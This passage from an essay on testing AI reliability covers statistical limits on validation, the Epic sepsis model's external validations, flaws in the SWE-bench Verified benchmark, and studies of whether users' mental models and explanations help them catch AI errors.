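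Another way is to have three teams write the program separately and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tried 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli show that a tester could easily miss this. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, and pairs fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence would think the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

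Faster testing helps only with systems that have idle time between inputs. A program that gets one input a day, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could reach the target after about 16 months of testing. A flight control system gets ten or more inputs every second of the flight, so it has no idle time to skip. A chest X-ray model gets inputs slowly, and a computer can easily run it on a million stored films, but films with known answers are scarce. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at their paper after 20 years, makes this point about software in general. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now about the test equipment and the answer key.

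### Evidence from outside the test

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean run should do to an observer's beliefs. For someone with no opinion about the program beforehand, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must already more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long. This leaves open where such a belief could come from.

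One source of confidence is experience with earlier products built by the same method. If ten out of ten have succeeded, a similar calculation puts the next one's chance of success at 11/12, or 92 per cent, which is far from certainty. Other sources are a simple design, small changes to a trusted predecessor, and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini want engineers to use all of these and to keep safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, but they calculate that even together the sources add only modest confidence. In *Design for Validation*, Sally Johnson and Butler argue that proofs are practical only for systems designed with proof in mind.

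This extra evidence is hard to get for learned models. A large network isn't simple, and retraining it may not be a small change. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write a formula that specifies which X-rays show pneumonia, so at most someone could prove narrower properties of the network.

Standards for conventional software face the same gap. The airliner software guidelines quoted by Littlewood and Strigini prescribe good practice and documentation but set no figure for software errors, because the committee had found no way of estimating them that it trusted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

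It is better to design systems so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let engineers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate protection. Testers can support such a figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible for many systems. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who took a figure like this as a universal limit, since the reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the resources available for testing.

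A radiologist who reads every film herself is a separate protection of this kind. The warning from the experiment with 27 versions applies to her too, because a film that is hard for the program may also be hard for her. If so, multiplying their error rates would underestimate how often both are wrong about the same film.

### True and false alarms

Even a well-measured error rate does not tell a doctor what to make of an alarm. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Now about 8 per cent of its alarms are true, though the program has not changed. In general, if a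 fraction π of patients are ill,

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Real alarms can perform worse than these. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint). Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of them. The last row of the table scales their results to 1,000 patients.

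| | Ill, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented program, common disease | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Invented program, rare disease | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Sepsis alarm, Boston area | 33 | 20 | 120 | 14.5% |

This alarm had a seemingly good AUC of 0.86. A hospital can't work out from that figure alone how many false alarms its nurses will have to answer, because an AUC doesn't reflect how many healthy patients there are for each ill one.

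### The Epic sepsis model

The Boston alarm is the second version of a model by Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. That version was a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, much as the two-input pneumonia model does, and converts the sum into a risk score. It produced a new score every 15 minutes.

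*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the alarms would have been for patients with sepsis. The team also examined what the model added to ordinary care, and found that it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

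Epic and the University of Michigan team measured the tool's accuracy against different definitions of sepsis, so Epic had not necessarily miscalculated. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and clinically irrelevant.

A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on the definition of sepsis used to score it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, using three established definitions. The first found 5,832 cases and gave an AUC of 0.89, the second found 3,881 and gave 0.85, and the third found 2,366 and gave 0.94. Although the third gave the highest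 AUC, only about 7 per cent of alarms were true under it, compared with 11 per cent under the first, at the alert thresholds that balanced misses and false alarms for each definition.

Later tests confirmed the problems with the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, and that 7.6 per cent of its alarms were true. The typical warning came no earlier than the sepsis.

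Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had done this. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at all four. Hospitals still needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, needed 37. At that detection rate, between 13 and 26 per cent of alarms were correct. At Michigan, the model had no reliable score for 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because they began within an hour and before the first blood count. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

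The way testers count can matter as much as where they test. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they gave each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This method discards any earlier false alarms for patients with sepsis, and it requires knowing when the sepsis will begin, which nurses don't know. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. They used the untuned model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got better hourly results with tuned ones, so 0.62 is probably too low for a hospital that tunes its model. But the hourly count is still closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses receive alarms one at a time.

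### Testing the model with its user

Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds, to spare the staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause. Only the way people used the model changed, not its weights, but the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance, because early false alarms silenced later ones that would have been true.

A model can perform much better alone than when people use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three large language models (learned models that produce text) from 2024, and the others used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases.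 Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the other group. Testing the models on examination questions or with simulated patients did not predict how poorly participants would do with them.

These participants were not doctors, and a doctor would know better which symptoms to type in. Newer models may also be better at asking for what is missing. A hospital still can't assume that the 94.9 per cent figure applies to it, because its results will depend on both the model and the staff using it.

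The study in which doctors read films with and without qXR-Detect tested doctors and program together, so it is more informative for a hospital than the program's AUC. But its 18 doctors are also a sample. Even if none of them had a dangerous habit, such as passing every film the program leaves unmarked, the upper bound on the share of doctors who do would still be about 15 per cent, and testing the same doctors on more films would not lower it.

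### Faulty tests

Tests can also contain mistakes, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public projects. A language model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it has to write a fix. Automatic checks that the model cannot see decide whether the fix passes. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and AI companies used it widely to show their progress.

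In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentions, so a working repair fails if it uses another name. In another, the description mentions one fault, but the tests check for three.

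The audit also found mistakes in the models' favour. The projects are public, and every model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts, which must have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The description of one left out a setting that the checks required, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's later release notes while working on the problem.

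OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. It represents 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these 82 would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. At that level, further progress could easily come from memorised answers. OpenAI competes on this test, so it is not a neutral judge, but Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

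### The mathematics of tests

None of the calculations so far uses a model's weights, only probability. When Epic replaced a weighted sum with a collection of decision trees, the training mathematics changed completely, but Wong, Currey and colleagues could judge both versions with the same statistics. A hospital needs someone who can do this statistical work. A radiologist can do the most useful part on paper if she knows how common the disease is among her patients and how many patients like hers were in the test.

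Statistics alone would not have fixed the sepsis tests, because someone had to decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Wong, Currey and colleagues also suspect that the first version did badly partly because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection. A doctor could have spotted that in a list of the inputs without seeing any equations.

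## What hands-on practice teaches, and when knowing the mechanism adds to it

A hospital can test how often a model errs across a group of patients, but a nurse who hears a sepsis alarm has to decide about one patient, so she needs some idea of when the alarm tends to be wrong. Psychologists call this her mental model, meaning her picture of how a tool works or behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. That picture may include how the tool works inside, or it may just be a list of situations in which the tool errs.

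### Predicting, checking and correcting

During hands-on practice, a user predicts whether the tool will be right about a case, finds out whether it was, and revises her expectations of the tool if she guessed wrong. A radiologist might at first trust every mark the program makes near the collarbone. If CT scans then show nothing wrong at several of the marked spots, she will start to expect false alarms there.

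An invented example shows how much such a lesson can help. Suppose a doctor working alone misjudges 10 per cent of films. A program misjudges 5 per cent of films from most patients, but 40 per cent of films from patients with scarred lungs, and those films make up a tenth of the total.

| What the doctor does | Films misjudged |
|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 10% |
| Always follows the program | 8.5% |
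| Follows it except on scarred lungs | 5.5% |
| Follows it except on a different tenth of films, where it errs no more than usual | 9% |

The third figure is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10. The doctor in the last row is wrong about where the program errs, and she does slightly worse than a doctor who follows it blindly.

A doctor can get down to 5.5 per cent only if she finds out that scarred lungs are the problem. She will learn this from ordinary work only if she gets accurate feedback soon after her predictions and sees a representative range of cases, including some failures. The program must also stay the same, because an update can change where it makes errors.

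### Why ordinary use is often not enough

The better the tool, the fewer failures there are to learn from. If a fault arises once in 500 uses, the chance of not meeting it in 200 uses is

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

Two out of three users will therefore not have seen the fault by then. A user needs about 1,500 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as for a test without failures. At ten uses a day, that takes 150 working days, and seeing the fault once may not show her what caused it.

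She also has to notice that something went wrong. If she notices only half the errors, she will see the fault on average once in 1,000 uses, and the chance of missing it over 200 uses rises to 0.82. She can also learn the wrong lesson from an error. When the radiologist and the program both miss a nodule, it may go undiscovered for a year, and meanwhile she remembers the case as one the program got right.

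People who train chemical plant operators have long had the same problems. Shepherd's *Training Process Control Skills* describes skill as knowing which readings call for a change, choosing an action and watching its effect. In a large plant the effect may not appear for several hours, so trainees must learn to choose an action from the current readings, and an instructor has to supply the missing feedback. The instructor should later withdraw this help so that trainees learn to manage with only the feedback they will have at work.

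Shepherd thinks operators need experience to learn to work independently, but that experience alone is unsatisfactory. Crucial events happen too rarely to practise on, and nobody can let beginners in a hazardous plant learn from their mistakes.

### Staged failures

Simulators solve both problems by producing failures on demand. *Process* (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990) describes a simulated distillery that distils a mixture from about 40 per cent alcohol to about 85 per cent. Six automatic controllers keep it steady, so an operator normally has little to do. The person running the session can set a malfunction, such as a leak or a stuck valve, to begin at a chosen second. The trainee must then notice it, find the cause, stabilise the plant and send an imaginary repair crew.

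Full simulators are expensive. Shepherd says a company rarely buys more than one, and its engineers want to use it too, so each trainee gets little time on it. He recommends cheaper exercises for single skills, such as still pictures of a control panel that show the symptoms of a fault. He thinks a full simulator is worth the money when a task is critical, difficult and rare, and mistakes can't be corrected.

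A hospital could cheaply stage failures of a program that reads X-rays by filling a folder with old films, some that the program misread and some that it read correctly. The trainee would predict which ones the program misread and then see the right answers. If it misread a fifth of the films in the folder, she may come to expect far too many errors at work, so she also has to learn the real error rate. And the folder can contain only errors that somebody has already found.

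### A control panel with a diagram of the inside

None of this training covers how the tool works internally. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing this helps. Forty people learned to use a power switch, a selector and two buttons to make one of a panel's four indicator lights flash.

Twenty of the 40 participants first studied a simple diagram with a short explanation, and had to pass a quiz on it. They learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank", a weapon from the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, which stored energy. The selector chose one accumulator, and a button released its energy to the weapon. The other 20 received no explanation. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures step by step, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.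 They practised each one until they had done it correctly three times in a row.

Kieras and Bovair tested everyone twice on the same day, and 37 people came back for another test about a week later. Four of the procedures contained unnecessary steps, which someone who understood the indicator lights could skip.

| | With the diagram | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
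| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken where possible, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught, after a week | 16.2 seconds | 19.2 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical gain at 20 per cent. People spent 19 minutes on average learning the diagram and saved less than 13 minutes in the training that followed, so using it took more time overall. But they remembered more and could simplify what they had learned.

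The gain was uneven, though, and after a week the two groups did not differ significantly on most procedures. Studying the diagram also made people more likely to conclude wrongly that the device could not work and to give up without pressing the button. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of their errors (roughly 49), against 5 per cent (roughly 15) in the other group.

In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapon did not fire. People with the diagram knew enough to infer that the weapon itself was broken and that trying the other accumulator would not help. About 80 per cent of them failed to make this inference and tried it anyway, only slightly fewer than the 90 per cent in the other group.

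Kieras and Bovair hypothesized that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer the operating steps from that knowledge. Someone who forgets a step can then work it out again. They tested this with ten new people, who had to discover the procedures themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five with the diagram tried about 9 actions per situation, and the five without it tried about 23. By the last run, both groups needed about 8.

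People who didn't know how the device worked inside found equally good procedures by trial and error. Conditions were close to ideal, since the device responded at once and a wrong guess wasted only a little time. Doctors can't learn about a sepsis alarm this way, because deliberately ignoring it to see what happens could harm a patient.

### Wiring and principles

The diagram came with a story, some invented physics and a description of which control connected to which part. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated this information in an experiment. The 30 participants again had to discover the procedures. Some learned the connections without any mention of *Star Trek*. Others read about the weapon's principles, including how matter reacts with antimatter and how the ship stores the energy in rings, but learned nothing about the controls.

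| Average number of actions tried | With the story and principles | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the connections | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Did not know the connections | 17.7 | 24.3 |

Kieras concluded that the connections mattered and that the general principles were unimportant. The connections clearly helped a great deal, but the evidence that the principles were unimportant is weaker. People who had read only about the principles needed fewer actions than people who had read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but each of these two groups had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

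Kieras's final report on the project, *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* (1985), gives two conditions for teaching users how a device works. The knowledge must be specific enough for them to infer the exact steps, and inferring the steps must have some advantage over memorising them. The telephone system fails the second because anyone can learn to use a telephone by rote. Text editors often fail the first. Kieras points out that a user can't infer from any principle of computing that she must type "EUN" to leave the program, because its designer simply chose those letters. Psychologists had almost always failed to show that people use an editor better if they know how it works.

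The report also mentions that people who train repair technicians commonly find courses in electronics theory to be of little or no use for troubleshooting. A technician usually has to find the defective module in a machine and replace it. She finds it by following the power or the signal from one module to the next, so she needs to know how the modules connect but not how a transistor works. Theory becomes important when she has to repair the module itself.

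Experience with similar devices can also mislead. In another of the project's experiments, electronics experts had to connect an indicator light to a laboratory stimulator, an unfamiliar instrument used in physiology. They could choose how much of the instructions to read. Many read only the statement of the task, plugged the light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time trying to make it work. A radiologist who has used one X-ray program for years could make the same kind of mistake with a rival product.

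### Rules for finding faults

Jelsma and Bijlstra report that traditional training for plant operators overemphasised theory, and that operators should instead learn procedures for dealing with faults. They summarise studies in which people looked for a faulty element in a network, or kept fluid moving through tanks while valves failed. They caution that results from such simplified tasks may be less valid for real plants.

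Shepherd describes a course, based on work by Marshall and colleagues, that taught operators five to ten rules of thumb. One rule is to look for where the trouble starts. If material flows through the plant in one direction, this will be near the abnormal reading that is furthest upstream. Another is to check whether the automatic controllers in that area are working properly. If they are, but a vessel is too full and little is coming out of it, the outlet pipe is probably blocked.

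Operators still need some knowledge of the mechanism to use the rules. To look upstream, an operator has to know which way the material flows, and to check a controller, she has to know what it is supposed to do. The course therefore taught these things first. They are much more like the connections in Kieras's diagram than like the chemistry of the plant. The rule about looking upstream also works only if the plant does not feed material back to an earlier stage, so someone has to know the plant well enough to say where the rule holds.

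Trainers want operators to cope with faults they have never seen. A trainee who memorises what the panel looks like for each fault in the course may recognise those faults again, but has no method for diagnosing a new one. In the course Shepherd describes, the instructor hides every reading until the trainee asks for it, and can see from her requests whether she is following the diagnostic rules or guessing from a familiar pattern. Shepherd says the rules carry over to unfamiliar faults, but he gives no figures for how well.

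### Learning where a model errs

A large network comes with no such diagram, so a radiologist has to learn from its record or from experience which films it misreads. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn a model's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

They hired 25 people online for each version of a game. The players watched objects go by on an assembly line, and a simulated AI adviser called Marvin told them whether each object was defective. A player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer for no gain or loss. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

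4p − 16(1 − p)

cents, so it pays only if p is above 0.8. Players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, because the rule for defects was random. They could do well only by learning when Marvin erred.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One player first lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject Marvin's answers about those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to reject those answers too, and made the same mistake again with a small red one. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour did not matter, even though she got immediate feedback, Marvin's errors were perfectly regular, and there were only three visible features to consider.

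Players scored lower when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally when the objects had more features. Irregular errors were a bigger problem. When Marvin erred on some of the objects that fitted a description and none of the rest, players learned more slowly but still improved. In another version, Marvin erred on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the description and 15 per cent of the rest, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout the game.

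The payoffs may explain part of this failure. Even a player who knew the description exactly would have earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average by accepting Marvin's answer about the other objects, so players had little reason to learn it. But real models probably resemble this version more than the one with small circles. Bansal and colleagues point out that a model's errors can look irregular to a user who relies on different features than the model does. A Covid detector that responds to the space above a patient's shoulders will seem to err at random to a doctor looking at the lungs.

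Marvin was a fixed rule rather than a learned model, so better AI since 2019 does not overturn what the game showed about people. But the game did not test the skill of a domain expert. A radiologist can often see for herself that a mark is wrong, whereas the players had only Marvin's record to go on. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, to remove people who were not trying, which may make learning look somewhat easier than it was.

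### Choosing the examples

A teacher who already knows where a model errs can spare users much of this trial and error. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a procedure for choosing which examples to teach. It assumes that a person facing a new case recalls similar cases from her training and does what would have been right in them. If she recalls none, she falls back on her earlier habits. The procedure picks examples one at a time, each with a region of similar cases around it, and always chooses the one that would most reduce the joint errors of the person and the AI.

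In the lesson, the person answers the example herself and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees what the cases in the surrounding region have in common and writes in her own words whether to trust the AI on such cases. Mozannar and colleagues tried this with people hired online, who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. About half of those who took the lessons correctly identified where the AI erred, and these people did better at the task.

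The other half took the same lessons without learning where the AI erred. Those who did learn this scored better, but they may have been more able or more attentive from the start, so their scores alone do not show how much the teaching helped.

Users can also learn where a model errs from a written description. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people received short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Three experiments showed that this could improve how well people and the AI performed together. How much it helped depended on how obvious the errors were without the descriptions, and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

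A written warning seems especially useful for rare faults, because a user can read in a minute about a fault that she would probably not meet in her first 200 uses. But neither warnings nor chosen examples can cover errors that testers have not found. Researchers also know little about which kinds of error are hardest for users to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on people working with AI, describes comparisons between patterns of error as scarce.

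### The counterpart of a wiring diagram

Explaining how a learned model works can also make users less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter with an AI assistant. One group watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

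Rismani and colleagues expected people who knew how the assistant works to catch more of its mistakes. In a pilot study with eight people, 11 per cent of the suggestions that such people accepted contained mistakes, against 22 per cent for the others. In the main study, however, people who had seen the explanation tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors, even though they understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

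Kieras's first condition offers another reason why the explanation did not help. A person who knows how an assistant produces sentences can't infer which one contains a mistake, so she still has to read them. One study of 48 people writing one kind of letter does not show that such explanations generally do harm, but it does show that better understanding need not lead to better checking.

The result is different when users can learn what to do from an explanation. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to work the controls. A driver who knows what the system responds to can infer when she will have to brake.

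A description of what goes into a learned model and what happens to the result is the closest thing it has to a wiring diagram. With such a description, a nurse can discount a score from the first Epic sepsis model that rises after an antibiotic order, and a radiologist can doubt a dotted box more than a solid one. Neither could infer this from the equations used to adjust the weights during training, which have much the same role here as the physics of the phaser bank.

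## Whether technical knowledge and explanations protect users of AI from its errors

In principle, a user who knows what goes into a model can infer some of its errors. Several experiments have tested whether people do so. Researchers showed users a model's formula, gave them a picture of what had influenced its output, or sent them on a course about AI, and then observed how they responded when the output was wrong. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output that the user could have recognized as wrong.

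Very few studies teach users the mathematics of training, so most of the evidence is indirect and concerns other kinds of knowledge, such as the function a very simple model has learned or a general idea of how AI works and fails.

### Users who could see the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum, like the score in the two-input pneumonia model, and the weights are called coefficients. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, hired online. Some saw the formula with its coefficients and a short description in plain English, and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either eight facts about the apartment or just two, the number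 of bathrooms and the floor area. A further group had no model.

The participants who were given a model practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then judged ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

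People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula, although on average participants would have done better by simply adopting the model's prediction. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The other odd apartment, a real one, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price better than people with one, and among those with a model, seeing the formula made the estimates worse. A second experiment with 750 people and typical American prices gave much the same results.

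The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew they would get a model's help. Those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note told some participants that an apartment was unusual, which nearly eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. This fits another result, that people who saw the longer formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

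Participants could see the whole learned function, because a linear regression has no hidden part. In that respect this is the best possible case for technical knowledge. But nobody taught them to reason from the formula, and the only check of their understanding before they started was a question about how many facts it used. Someone used to linear formulas knows that each bathroom adds the same amount to the predicted price of every apartment. She could work out that the prediction will be too high where bathrooms outnumber bedrooms, even before seeing such an apartment. An estate agent might notice the problem without the formula. The experiments tested laypeople who were shown some mathematics, and people who have learned to use it might do better.

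Technical knowledge and explanations might protect users only when the model is simple. The first Epic sepsis model was a weighted sum, so a person who had its coefficients could have reasoned about them, but people can't do the same with the weights of a large image network.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

For large networks, developers offer explanations in place of a readable formula. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes several types. The most widely used type shows which parts of the input mattered most for an output, for example by colouring regions of an X-ray. Another shows how the input would have to change for the output to change, for example what credit score a refused applicant would need to get a loan. A third identifies the training cases that influenced the output most.

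Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American hospitals. The clinicians read about patients who could not breathe properly, saw their X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. They then judged six cases with a model's help. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also received heatmaps.

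| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary model did good, and the heatmaps made little difference. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the heatmaps' benefit with the biased model at 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have made matters slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. The study showed that they did not solve the problem, but it did not show that they had no effect.

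According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age, then presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had enough information to reject the output, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

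Sarah Jabbour's own explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A person who has never used such a map may mistake the colours for signs of disease. Even someone who reads it correctly learns only which regions influenced the score. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that the map does not reveal what the model detected in those regions. If the map highlights the lung, the model may have responded to an infection or to something else there.

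The disappointing result matters because regulators had relied on this kind of check. The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The European Union's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but Abgrall and colleagues note that it does not prescribe explanation tools.

### Explanations that do not match the model

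Heatmaps and similar explanations can also be false. Some methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and then explain the imitation. The pneumonia model with two inputs shows how this can go wrong. Take the version that gives a weight of 0.2 to a dense patch in the lung and 0.8 to the bedside machine. On the hospital's 100 films, where the two always occurred together, its score was always 1 or 0. The formula

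s = x₁

in which only the patch counts, reproduces all 100 scores exactly. A method that looked for the simplest imitation could settle on it and report that the model goes by the patch. In truth, if the patch disappears from a bedside film, the score falls only from 1 to 0.8 and the program still marks the film.

A doctor who received this explanation would find it medically sensible and might trust the model more. But she needed the explanation because she did not know how the model worked, so she could not check it against the model. Yilun Zhou, a researcher quoted by MIT News, calls this circular. Abgrall and colleagues report that even the best methods often give incomplete or misleading explanations, especially for complex models, and that there is no standard way to measure their accuracy.

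The mathematics is useful here because someone who knows how the imitation was fitted will realise that these 100 films cannot separate the two inputs, and will ask for films on which only one of them is present. But it is the person choosing the explanation method who needs to know this, since a radiologist who reads its output between two patients will hardly have time to request new films.

Explanations have helped people who had time to examine the model itself, with no patient waiting for a decision. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded facts about each patient. Closer examination showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Such a visit is a sign of how ill a patient is, but the model would go wrong if the hospital changed its arrangements for priests. DeGrave and colleagues also found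 that Covid detectors relied on the letter "R" printed beside the right side of an X-ray.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce ordinary users' overreliance on AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which explanations made people trust correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while links to sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the others. Users can check an answer against a source, but an explanation may only make the answer sound better.

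Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health at MIT, goes further and says that "explanations make people, both experts and nonexperts, overconfident". In the heatmap trial, however, clinicians who saw heatmaps did no worse with the biased model than those who did not, and perhaps slightly better. Whether an explanation does harm probably depends on what it looks like and how much work it takes to read.

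### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

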